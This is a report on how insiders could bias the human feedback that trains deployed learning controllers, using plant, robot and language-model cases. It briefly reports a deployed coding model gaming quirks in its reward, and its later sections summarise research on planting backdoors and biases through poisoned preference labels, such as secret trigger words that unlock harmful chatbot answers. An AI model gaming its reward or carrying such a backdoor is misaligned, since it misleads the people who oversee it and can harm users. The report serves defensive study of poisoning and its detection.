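# Insider Manipulation of Human Feedback to Deployed Learning Controllers

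## How deployed systems learn from people, and who can bias what they learn

A learning controller is software that controls a machine, plant or service, and that its owners keep updating with data gathered while it is in use. Some of the data come from sensors and some from people, such as an operator who rates a decision, picks the better of two options, approves a recommendation, or takes over and does the job by hand. The feedback channel is the whole path these judgements take to reach training, including the people, their accounts, the interface, the storage and the update procedure.

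Anyone with legitimate access to that path is an insider. An insider who deliberately enters false judgements can change how the controller behaves without editing its code. Small falsehoods entered over weeks or months bias the controller gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden change.

There is no known public case of an insider deliberately biasing the feedback to a live learning controller. The evidence comes from related cases, and how far it applies depends a good deal on how the feedback loop between people and the controller works.

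### From one judgement to a changed action

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) shows that loop step by step in process control, using a simulated penicillin reactor. The researchers started with a mediocre controller, a neural network that sets how much nutrient flows in. A process expert looked at two ten-minute snippets of reactor behaviour and chose the better one. The software saved both snippets with the choice, which is called a preference label. The researchers collected 2,133 labels from 350 snippets, so each snippet appeared in about twelve comparisons on average.

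Three neural networks then learned to predict the labels, and their averaged output served as the reward model, which scores any action taken in any state of the reactor. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, adjusted the controller over half a million simulated steps. In this way, the clicks that produced the labels changed how much nutrient the controller feeds into the tank. The three best resulting controllers had average returns of 103 to 107, against 96 for the original, and never violated the reactor's limit on biomass.

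For insider risk, the labelling method matters more than the headline result. The researchers watched how the expert labelled, wrote the expert's habits down as rules (for example, snippets that break the biomass limit lose), and used the rules to label many pairs automatically. The expert still judged the hard trade-offs. This saves labour and does no harm if the expert is honest. In a live system, the same shortcut would apply an insider's habits to comparisons the insider never saw.

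The simulation stops before release. The best public description of that step comes from Cursor, a software company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests it for regressions, and ships the new version if the tests look good.

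Those users are customers, and the batches are so large that any one person's share of the signal is tiny. But in a plant with a dozen operators, each might supply a twelfth of everything the controller learns from people.

Cursor's loop also went wrong twice. The pipeline originally threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these commands were never penalized, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it would probably fail. Later, a quirk in the reward made it safer for Composer to ask a clarifying question than to attempt a risky edit, and the rate of edits began to fall until monitoring caught the problem. Both failures came from the rules about which judgements to keep and how to score them, without anyone falsifying data. Whoever controls those rules can therefore bias the model while leaving every individual label true.

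### Forms of feedback

The penicillin expert gave comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to A and B. The formula depends only on the gap between them. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%.

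Training runs the formula backwards. If people chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap that best fits is ln(73/27), which is about 1. Now let an insider flip ten of the labels that favoured A. The count falls to 63, and the fitted gap to ln(63/37), about 0.53. Ten false labels in a hundred have roughly halved how much better A appears to be, though A still wins. (A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so no single pair moves this freely.)

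When A and B are stretches of time, r_A is the sum of the scores for every moment in the stretch. The label covers the whole stretch, so training has to infer which moment accounts for it. Gerold and colleagues found that this makes the length of the snippets surprisingly important. With twenty-minute snippets, the expert tended to favour high biomass, which promises more penicillin later, and two of the three best controllers broke the biomass limit, 171 and 283 times over 100 simulated runs. With five-minute snippets, none of the best three broke it, but they produced less. The labelling procedure was the same and the labels were honest in both cases, so whether the controllers stayed within the limit depended on snippet length, which is a display setting.

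Each rating applies to a single output. In 2023, ChatGPT's interface offered a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a comment box, and users who regenerated a response could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 people about these features and concluded that the design encourages simple, frequent, individual feedback and discourages discussion among users. That may be acceptable for a company with millions of users, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without a comment is almost useless for finding out later why a particular operator's ratings changed.

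One bit of human feedback per run can influence what a whole fleet learns. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share a single policy (the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does), and operators mark each run as a success or a failure. Actions from successful runs go into a shared set of examples for the whole fleet to imitate. When a run fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, looks for similar moments in successful runs, and trains harder on those. The method raised the success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. However, a failed run wrongly marked as a success would add its actions to the examples that every robot imitates.

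Approval is a narrower form of feedback, because the person can only accept or refuse what the controller proposes. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. The company credits this kind of training with a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

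A correction carries the most information because the person supplies the action that the controller should have taken. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. They pooled human interventions with data from the robots' own attempts and sent the updated policy to all 16 robots. Systems differ in how much weight they give such corrections during training, and that weight affects how much damage a false correction can do.

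Some methods skip the reward model and train the controller on the labels directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, and Gerold and colleagues tried a closely related method on the penicillin reactor. It achieved a return of 112, the highest of any controller they had trained on preferences, but each of its three best controllers broke the biomass limit more than 1,500 times, by small amounts. Skipping the reward model also makes auditing harder. The researchers could plot their reward model as a map and see that it had not located the limit properly, but they could not do this for a controller trained without one.

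### A deployed case: the ENEOS butadiene column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used reinforcement learning to run part of a chemical plant since 2022. The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article marked "Produced with support from Yokogawa". Yokogawa supplied the controller, so its performance figures are best read as coming from the vendor and its customer.

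The controller runs a distillation tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. They checked its behaviour against their own knowledge of the process and retrained it when they could not explain an action or see the energy benefit.

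For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system by hand. After that, the controller operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-offs) stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off at any time.

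In early 2022, the system ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. ENEOS says steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control, and that the system has now been in routine production for more than four years.

Control Global does not describe any continuous learning from operators. The six months of acceptances served to test the controller and build trust, and nothing in the article suggests that they became training data. Yokogawa (2023) also suggests that the model was fixed, since it lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant. The column therefore shows how a careful company puts a learned controller in charge of real equipment, but it is not an example of a live feedback channel. On this account, an operator who began rejecting good recommendations in month four might have delayed the project but would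 not have retrained the controller.

It is still a useful case because a feedback channel would be easy to add, by saving the acceptances and retraining on them every month. The limits, alarms and interlocks would still block dangerous settings, but they might not catch a controller that drifted, within the permitted range, towards using more steam than it needs. Such a bias would cost money every day and could do so without ever setting off an alarm.

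### How common live learning from staff is

Deployed systems that keep learning seem to be rare, although nobody appears to have counted them. In *Position*, a conference paper that urges companies to let deployed systems keep learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) concede that most developers train a system, freeze it and retrain only when performance slips. Live examples would support their case, and they analyse two from production, neither of which learns from its company's own operators: Cursor Tab and the matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which has updated itself from the outcomes of rides since 2021.

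In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 deployments of AI agents built on language models in depth. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with no further training, five used some fine-tuning on examples, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of effort and breaks when the underlying model changes. However, 74% of the practitioners who answered a survey question on evaluation relied on people to check outputs, and in several deployments experts approved each action before it went ahead. The data date from April to November 2025, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of prevalence, but they suggest that many organisations already collect human judgements without training on them.

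Industrial control looks similar. According to Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers*, most deployments train offline on a digital copy of the plant, validate at length and then allow only limited online learning. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) singles out one controller as pioneering. It regulated acidity in open photobioreactors, and engineers fine-tuned it every day during operation, but it was first trained on a conventional controller's records, and the survey mentions no labels from staff. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a study at a German research factory, treats online learning as future work that "appears feasible" once safe exploration is solved and data needs are met.

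Robots are further along. In 2026, both fleets described above learned from operators' labels or interventions during operation, though the systems' developers ran those projects. *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) repeats the robot maker AgiBot's claim that its machines learn new skills on a pilot production line within tens of minutes.

The closest thing to a commercial product that staff teach while it works is a Microsoft security agent. It sorts security alerts, closes the ones it classes as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. An analyst who disagrees with its verdict on a reported email can change the verdict, write a reason in plain language, preview the "lesson" that the agent draws from it, and save that lesson to the agent's memory. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when similar emails arrive. The feature covers only email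 alerts and doesn't change any weights, but a false lesson could still lead the agent to close reports of real phishing.

### Who can bias the channel

Three kinds of actor come up again and again, and they differ in what they can see, alter and repeat.

| Actor | Can see | Can alter | Can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The live process, the controller's proposals and, with time, how it responds to feedback | Ratings, approvals and corrections during a shift | Every shift, possibly for years |
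| Contractor | The items in a labelling queue, usually without the plant around them | Labels, often in bulk | While the contract lasts, on items that someone else selects |
| Holder of a compromised account | Whatever the account displays | Whatever the account's permissions allow | Until the owner notices or an administrator cuts off access |

Operators are best placed to see how their feedback changes a controller. Someone who watches it all day can notice that it now backs off earlier than it did last month and adjust the next round of feedback accordingly. A contractor who labels snippets for a distant plant may never learn whether a false label had any effect, but can enter far more of them. Someone using a stolen account benefits from the owner's good reputation but is unlikely to share the owner's habits. Their feedback will be logged under the owner's name, so a sudden change in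 working hours or labelling style may be the only clue.

How much an insider can bias what a system learns depends more on their permissions than on their job title. Microsoft requires anyone who teaches its agent to have at least the agent's own permissions, and allows only a security administrator to reject feedback. It accepts feedback only once per alert, which limits repetition, and records who gave each piece and when. By contrast, appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems*, a promotional page, advertises a controller whose reward function the operator can adjust on the fly, even after training. An insider with that control can change the goal directly instead of giving false labels. This is quicker, but if the system logs the change, it leaves one logged event instead of many small ones.

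### Telling gradual bias from honest change

By definition, gradual bias is deliberate. Everything else that moves feedback over time is innocent, and there is a lot of it.

Honest labelling errors tend to go in both directions, so they partly cancel. Suppose a careless labeller gets ten of the earlier 100 comparisons wrong at random. Since 73 of the 100 labels favoured A, about seven of the errors would change a label from A to B and three from B to A, and the fitted gap would fall from 1 to about 0.77. The insider's ten flips all went from A to B and lowered the gap to 0.53, which is about twice as large a drop.

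Fatigue should produce quicker and less careful choices near the end of a shift. Sincere disagreement is steadier over time and harder to classify. The penicillin expert had to weigh product now against biomass that would make product later, and two competent people could disagree about that tradeoff throughout their careers.

Drift is any change over time in data or behaviour, whatever its cause, and often no person causes it. Behdin and colleagues list several natural sources: seasons, ageing hardware, new goals set by management, and the controller's own actions, which alter the conditions it faces next. An operator whose labels change because a valve has worn is doing the job well.

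An operator who has had a scare can be hard to tell from a saboteur. Suppose the butadiene column did learn from approvals, and one night the liquid level rose almost to the alarm, though nothing spilled and no product was wasted. From then on, the operator who was on duty that night rejects every recommendation that gives up some safety margin to save steam. Each rejection is minor, but they all push in the same direction and continue for months. A saboteur who wanted to waste steam would leave the same record. The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish the two because it uses only the operator's choices, not the reasons for them.

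Automatic checks may even catch the wrong person. Microsoft's agent flags feedback that conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar email. It will therefore flag feedback from an honest analyst who changes their mind after an incident, but not from someone who has given consistently biased feedback since their first day.

Other evidence helps a little. An honest change in an operator's labels should begin at a datable event, be mostly limited to similar situations, and perhaps also appear in the labels of colleagues who were on the same shift. A written reason would help more, if the interface asks for one. None of this is conclusive, because a patient insider could wait for a real near miss and use it as cover. The operator may also be right, and the near miss may have revealed a risk missing from the simulator. The plant can measure the change, decide whether it wants a more cautious column,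 and keep or discard the labels accordingly, without first settling whether the operator was honest.

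## What theory says about how far biased feedback can move a controller

How far one operator's false labels move a controller depends first on how strongly the other raters disagree. Suppose honest raters prefer action A to action B 70% of the time, and a share e of all labels comes from someone who always chooses B. In the training data, A then wins at a rate of

0.70 × (1 − e)

With a 5% share, A wins 66.5% of the time instead of 70%. The insider needs a share of about 28.6% to bring A down to 50%, where the data stop favouring it. But if honest raters prefer A only 52% of the time, about 3.8% is enough. For any honest rate p above one half, the share that produces a tie is 1 − 1/(2p).

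This insider is a little weaker than the one in the earlier example, who flipped ten labels that would all have favoured A. Someone who always chooses B would have honestly chosen B 30% of the time, so supplying 5% of the labels changes only 3.5 in a hundred.

The effect of the drop from 70% to 66.5% depends on the controller. A controller that picks the action with the higher score behaves exactly as before until the rate falls below 50%, when it switches completely. If the controller can set a valve anywhere between open and shut, the size of the gap between the scores matters too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap has fallen from 0.85 to 0.69, so the valve may move a little straight away.

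Comparisons between nearly equal options take the fewest false labels to reverse, and a plant that already runs well probably has many of them. The penicillin study used rules to label the clear cases and an expert to label the hard ones. If a live plant divided the labelling the same way, an insider serving as the expert would receive exactly these comparisons.

An insider's share of all labels can also greatly understate their influence on a particular kind of decision. Suppose a plant collects 10,000 labels, and one night operator supplies 200 of them, or 2%. Only 100 of the 10,000 concern restarts after a power cut, and since most of those happened at night, 40 of them, or 40%, came from this operator. If the operator always labels against A for restarts, A's rate there falls from an honest 70% to 42%, which reverses the preference. If the operator is honest the rest of the time, the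 bias changes about 28 of the 10,000 labels and lowers A's overall rate by less than a third of a percentage point, too little for anyone watching the overall average to notice.

Bias is also hardest to detect in rare states, where there are few labels and random variation is largest. With 100 honest labels, the estimate of a true 70% rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, more than the 3.5 points that a 5% share of biased labels would take off.

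(In a real reward model, honest labels from similar situations also pull the restart scores back towards the truth, and false restart labels leak into other situations. So the sum shows where to look first, but it can't predict what the controller will do.)

### A controller that learns from falsified costs

Counting labels shows when a preference reverses. To work out how far a continuous setting moves, one needs a model of the controller. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, did this for linear-quadratic control, a standard textbook design. "Linear" means that the plant's next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the control action, plus some noise. "Quadratic" refers to the cost at each step:

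cost = x′Dx + d′x + r + u′Eu

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state, such as a level and a temperature, and u is the control action. The weights in D penalise the squared distance from the desired state, and those in E penalise effort. The linear term d shifts the desired state, and r is a constant. The controller chooses actions to minimise the expected total future cost, with later costs counting for less.

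With one state x, adding the linear term −2x to the cost x² moves the minimum from x = 0 to x = 1. If effort carries no penalty, a learner that infers the new cost from its records will steer the plant toward 1 instead of 0.

The best policy has the form u = Kx + k, where K sets how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation and k is a constant offset. In Huang and Zhu's setting, the learner isn't given the weights and has to learn from recorded costs, which the attacker falsifies. Huang and Zhu point out that these costs may come from people, for example from clicks or someone's dissatisfaction with a robot.

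Their first result is that slightly falsified weights can change the policy only slightly. When the falsified weights are close to the true ones, the change in K is at most a constant times the change in D, plus another constant times the change in E. A similar bound holds for k. These bounds hold because the best policy comes from an equation whose solution varies smoothly with the weights.

The constants depend on the plant. One factor in them is 1/(1 − γρ²), where γ is the discount factor on later costs and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when the controlled plant settles more slowly. With γ at 0.9, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 makes this factor about 6.6 times larger. The theoretical guarantees are therefore weaker for plants that settle slowly. They are also weaker when control effort is lightly penalized.

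The bound helps less against an insider than against honest error. A small change in policy can still take a plant past a safety limit if it was running close to that limit. The bound depends on the total distance between the true and the falsified weights, however many steps the insider takes to cover it. On this theory, spreading the bias over a year doesn't let the insider move the policy any further, though it makes each step harder to notice.

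The second result is that no falsification of the costs can teach the learner certain policies. A policy that makes the plant unstable is never optimal for the costs Huang and Zhu allow, and neither are some stable policies. Suppose a tank's level stays put unless the controller acts, and a policy responds to a level 10 cm too high by taking it to 5 cm too low, then 2.5 cm too high, and so on. The level eventually settles, but overshooting takes extra effort and leaves the tank off target, so no choice of non-negative penalties makes this policy optimal. An insider who can only alter costs of this form therefore cannot teach it. Huang and Zhu give conditions for checking whether a particular policy can be taught.

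An attacker can still change a controller's behavior considerably. The researchers simulated a vehicle moving in three dimensions that should come to rest at the origin, (0, 0, 0). The learner had records of 400 time steps. After the attacker falsified the recorded costs, it learned a policy that takes the vehicle to (1, 0, −1), a position the researchers designated as dangerous, and holds it there. The attacker's target policy had the same K as the correct one and differed only in the offset k. A test of how smoothly the vehicle recovers from a disturbance would not reveal the attack, because the vehicle recovers just as well but comes to rest at the wrong position.

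The falsification changed the cost data by 2.296%, which is the size of the whole change over 400 steps divided by the size of the whole cost signal. A typical change was about 0.11 on a typical cost of about 4.8. The attacker could alter every record slightly, whereas a rater who supplies 2.3% of the labels can falsify only those. The closest human equivalent would be a whole crew marking every decision slightly too low, which would require far more people to collude than the percentage suggests.

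A small change in the signal can also come from a large change in the weights. In a second simulation, the vehicle learned online from falsified costs and converged on nearly the same wrong policy over about 22 policy updates. Once the vehicle had settled, the false costs stayed close to the true ones. But the weights behind them differed from the true weights by a total of 1.81, while the true weights add up to about 3.3 on the same measure. The bound on policy change applies to the weights, so someone who watches only the signal may badly underestimate how far the policy can move.

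### Teaching any policy by changing rewards

The quadratic cost limits what an attacker can teach because its form is fixed. This limit disappears when the reward can take any form. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues studied learners with a finite number of states and actions and a separate reward for each state-action pair in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020). They proved that an attacker who can change these rewards freely can make any policy optimal. A neural-network reward model like the one for the penicillin reactor is probably closer to this case, because it can take many more shapes than a quadratic cost.

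To make a target policy optimal, the attacker has to make it beat every "neighbour", meaning a policy that differs from it in only one state. With four states and two actions, only four of the 15 rival policies are neighbours. The better the neighbours really are than the target, the more the attacker has to falsify. A policy that is nearly as good as the best one therefore takes little falsification to teach, and a terrible one takes a lot. The labels showed the same pattern, since reversing a 52% preference took a far smaller share of them than reversing a 70% preference.

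Rakhsha and colleagues found a more worrying attack on controllers that learn while they run, in which the attacker can falsify only the rewards for actions outside the target policy. The learner tries those actions less often as it comes to follow the target policy, so there is less to falsify. For any learner whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, the average falsification per step does too. In their simulations, the learner ended up following the attacker's policy while the average falsification per step fell.

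Someone who taught a distillation column's controller to waste steam in this way would enter many false ratings in the early weeks and few later. An auditor who sampled only last month's ratings might find almost nothing wrong, even though the column was still wasting steam.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the plant completely and can intercept every reward, which an operator who works one shift in four can't do. Whenever the controller tried an economical setting on another shift, honest colleagues would rate it well, and their ratings would pull the policy back. The result applies much better to a compromised database, or to a plant where one person does nearly all the rating, than to a single member of a large crew.

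### From rewards to comparisons

Most raters choose between two options and can't enter an arbitrary number. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to that case. The attacker in the paper adds false comparisons to an honest dataset and tries to use as few as possible.

For training with a reward model, the argument is roughly that honest labels pull the model away from the scores the attacker wants, and each false comparison pulls it back. The Bradley–Terry formula limits the pull of a single comparison, so the number of false comparisons that will suffice is the total honest pull divided by the maximum pull of one false comparison. If the honest data already support the target policy, no false comparisons are needed.

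The resulting bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest labels. This doesn't prove that a large dataset is protected, because the bound gives a number of false labels that is certain to be enough, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also proved a minimum number, but it falls as honest data accumulate and eventually guarantees nothing.

According to one theorem, the further the attacker's target lies from the policy that training started from, the harder DPO is to move compared with training through a reward model. An attacker who biases feedback gradually avoids this difficulty by aiming for a nearby policy each time. If every monthly release becomes the starting point for the next, the distance starts again from zero each month. The theorem covers a single round of training, and how the two methods compare over twenty rounds is an open question.

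The attacker in this theory can also invent pairs of options that differ in whatever way is most useful. An operator who can only judge pairs selected by the software would probably need more labels. An operator who can take over the plant, produce some behaviour and then rate it is closer to the theory's attacker.

### Falsified records of the plant

Three papers from 2026 study manipulation of the sensor records that engineers use to design a controller, rather than human feedback. They are relevant here because a learning controller uses both kinds of data and the theory of detection is more developed for sensors.

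In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker can rewrite the stored readings so that they describe a plant that could exist but doesn't, and that any linear controller that stabilises this imaginary plant makes the real one unstable. The attacker doesn't need to know the real plant's equations or how the engineers will design the controller.

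The alteration has to be large, because below a threshold at least one controller that suits the false data also stabilises the real plant. In a simulated chemical reactor, the falsified readings diverged from the true ones within a few time steps and then grew exponentially, so an engineer who knew the normal range would have a good chance of noticing. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, found that large falsifications could destabilise a simulated controller without changing a standard anomaly score, while smaller ones of the same kind left it stable.

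A far smaller falsification made the simulated vehicle stop in the wrong place, but that attacker had an easier goal, since the vehicle remained stable. An insider who works gradually is more likely to attempt this kind of change.

### Why no test on the data alone is enough

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no test can detect every falsification, because an altered dataset from one plant can be identical to an honest dataset from another.

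Two tanks and two gauges are enough to show why. At the first plant, gauge 1 measures tank one and gauge 2 measures tank two. Over three hours the gauges read:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Gauge 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The second plant has the same tanks, but its gauge 2 measures both tanks together. With the same water in the tanks, gauge 2 correctly reads 14, 17 and 15. An insider at the second plant then changes the stored readings of gauge 2 to 4, 5 and 4, which makes the two plants' files identical.

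Any test that uses only the file must give the same result for both plants, so it cannot flag the falsified plant without also flagging the honest one. More computing power or a better statistical method would not help, because nothing in the file distinguishes the two plants.

A controller designed from the second plant's file uses gauge 2 as the level in tank two. When it goes live and gauge 2 reads 14, it will treat tank two as far too full and start draining it.

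The proof rules out certainty from the data alone. An engineer who also knew the second plant's pipework would quickly see the problem. In older, model-based control, where engineers know what each sensor measures, spare sensors can expose a false one. Shinohara and colleagues show that this protection fails when the controller has to learn what the sensors measure from the same records, even if it knows that at most one gauge is false.

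Shinohara and colleagues also separate protected data, which the attacker cannot change, from unprotected data. If the attacker can put anything in the unprotected records, then some falsification could explain those records for any plant that fits the protected ones. The unprotected records therefore cannot rule out any such plant, and a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee can do no better than to ignore them. Nor can the designer certify a safety limit on a quantity whose records are unprotected, because even if the real plant respects the limit, the data cannot exclude one that breaks it. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every measurement with a hard safety limit belongs in protected storage.

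Protected data also make it possible to find falsified readings. The method first runs the controller on the protected records alone, with small random variations in its actions. The live measurements, which the theory assumes are clean, soon show how the unprotected quantities depend on the protected ones. The software can then calculate what the old unprotected readings should have been, and any difference from the stored values is falsification.

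A simulation tested the new method over 20 trials on an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a moving cart) with three sensors, one of them unprotected. An ordinary data-driven controller went unstable in every trial. A controller that used only protected data followed its targets well but broke the limit on the unprotected quantity. The new method broke that limit slightly at the start, before it had rebuilt the data, and then met all the limits.

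### How far this carries over to human labels

Several of the proof's assumptions poorly fit an operator who gives feedback with a mouse. The attacker in the proof knows everything about the plant and its data, an assumption that Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic but adopt to study the worst case. This attacker alters stored sensor outputs before the controller starts running, but leaves the record of control actions and all later measurements unchanged. The proof also assumes that the plant is linear and free of noise.

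The central argument doesn't depend on most of that, and it is even simpler for labels. Suppose A wins 66.5% of comparisons. The honest rate may be 66.5%, or it may be 70% with one rater in twenty always choosing B. Both produce the same totals, so no test on the totals can tell them apart. Recording who gave each label helps a great deal, because a rater who never chooses A stands out. But that rater may sincerely prefer B, like the operator who became cautious after a near miss.

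Labels can be useful even when they are unprotected. The claim that unprotected data are worthless assumes an attacker who can change an unprotected record by any amount, whereas a rater can change only their own labels, each of which counts once. Suppose the plant knows that at most 5% of the labels are false, in either direction, and A wins 66.5% of comparisons. Ignoring sampling error, between 64.7% and 70% of the honest labels must then favor A, so A is certainly the honest preference. A limit on the number of false sensor channels gave no such guarantee, but a limit on each person's share of the labels does, and the plant can enforce it without suspecting anyone.

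As the opening calculations suggested, the guarantee is weakest when the preference is close or one operator supplies many of the labels. If A wins only 52% of the time, a 5% limit leaves an honest rate anywhere from 49.5% to 54.7%, so honest labels might not favor A. For the restarts, where one operator supplied 40% of the labels, even a recorded rate of 70% could come from an honest rate of 50%. The plant therefore has to apply the limit separately to each important operating state.

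Shinohara and colleagues' remedy carries over to human feedback less well than the problem does. They could check earlier records against later, clean measurements. In a live feedback channel, the later labels come from the same people as the earlier ones, so a biased rater also biases the data that would serve as the check. Human judgement is also noisy, and their method recovers the old readings exactly only because the plant has no noise. They leave the noisy case to future work. Two honest raters will disagree about some pairs, and one rater may answer the same pair differently on another day, so nobody can calculate what a label should have been.

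Instruments can check part of an operator's judgement. If an operator marks a run as a failure because the product was off-specification, a protected laboratory record can confirm or contradict that. Claims about steam use, or about how close the level came to the alarm, can be checked in the same way. But no instrument measures how much steam a given safety margin is worth, and plants ask people for feedback because they need that kind of judgement.

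For those judgements, the nearest thing to protected data is a set of comparisons judged by people outside the audited group and stored where that group can't edit them. The set would need regular renewal, because drift can make last year's correct answer wrong, and enough examples of the rare states, which are the hardest to collect. Even then, it would show only that the two groups disagree, and somebody would have to decide which was right. That is acceptable for a question about saving steam. Where a limit must hold whatever the raters prefer, the plant has to enforce it with measurements they can't change, which is a good reason to keep separate alarms and interlocks like those ENEOS left in place.

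## Experiments with falsified preference labels

Most experiments on false preference labels use language models, because anyone can download large sets of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Researchers usually take one of these sets, swap the winner and loser in some comparisons or add false ones, and train a model on the result. They then compare it with a model trained on the unaltered data. The researchers stand in for the insider by altering the data themselves, so these experiments don't involve an actual dishonest rater.

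Experiments often use the same two training stages as the penicillin study, a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Together these are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other experiments use DPO, which skips the reward model, and this difference matters.

### From the reward model to the finished system

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people labelling the data. In the dataset it uses, from the AI company Anthropic, the same person writes a request to a chatbot and then picks the less harmful of two answers. The attacker adds a secret word to the request and picks the more harmful answer. The goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Anyone who knows the word could then get dangerous answers from the finished chatbot, while it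 would seem safe to everyone else.

A small number of false examples corrupted the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on honest data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When 212 of the roughly 42,500 training examples (0.5%) were false, that figure fell to 43% with the secret word present. At 4% false examples it fell to 30%, yet the chatbot trained with this reward model still answered safely. The backdoor appeared in the chatbot only when about 5% of the examples, or some 2,100, were false.

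Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons for the gap. The dishonest labeller can't rate what the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning, because the reward model does that. Honest labellers also disagree so often that the method has to tolerate wrong labels. They consider a 5% share probably impractical for an attacker. That judgement is reasonable for a company with a large pool of labellers, but not for a plant where a dozen operators do all the labelling.

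*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) reports that, in the most extreme case, an attack succeeded with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The study considers fake and compromised accounts and includes autonomous control among its test domains, so it is unusually close to the threat to a plant. But the attack is on the reward model, and the tenfold gap between corrupting the reward model and corrupting the chatbot suggests that a success there may not survive the second stage of training. A controller that simply picks whichever setting its reward model scores highest has no second stage that could reduce the error.

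The second stage can also strengthen the effect of false labels. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added false comparisons that rewarded a language model for mentioning a particular company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable way. In the second stage, the language model wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the picks. The researchers repeated this three times. In most cases, one round was enough to double the frequency of the rewarded mentions, without any new false labels.

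Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, meaning that the planted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers after the third round. Ten of the twelve attacks that planted favourable mentions reached 95% or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to teach, and five of the attacks that planted them ended at 3% or less.

The false comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues also put false answers among the examples that the language model learned to imitate at the start. These made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples, so the 1% figure understates the attack. For a plant, the growth from round to round is more worrying than the share of false data. A controller that retrains on its own highest-scoring runs might keep moving in the insider's direction after the insider goes back to labelling honestly.

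### Which labels the attacker falsifies

An attacker who can see the whole dataset can choose which labels to flip. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a method they call RankPoison to test how much this helps. The goal was to make a chatbot write longer answers without making it less safe. Longer answers cost more because providers usually charge by length, so the harm resembles that of a column that wastes steam while staying within its limits.

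The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a large public dataset about chatbot safety and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the result. When they chose the flips carefully, the model gave a longer answer than a model trained on the original labels to 73% of questions, compared with 57% when they flipped random pairs in which the longer answer had lost. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the chosen flips and to 13.7% with the random ones, so choosing the flips carefully made the attack both stronger and harder to notice. When the researchers chose flips only for their effect on length, 82% of answers were longer, but 16.7% were harmful.

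A rater who sees only their own queue could not choose this well which labels to flip. Choosing also gave no advantage when Wang and colleagues lowered the share of flipped labels to 1%.

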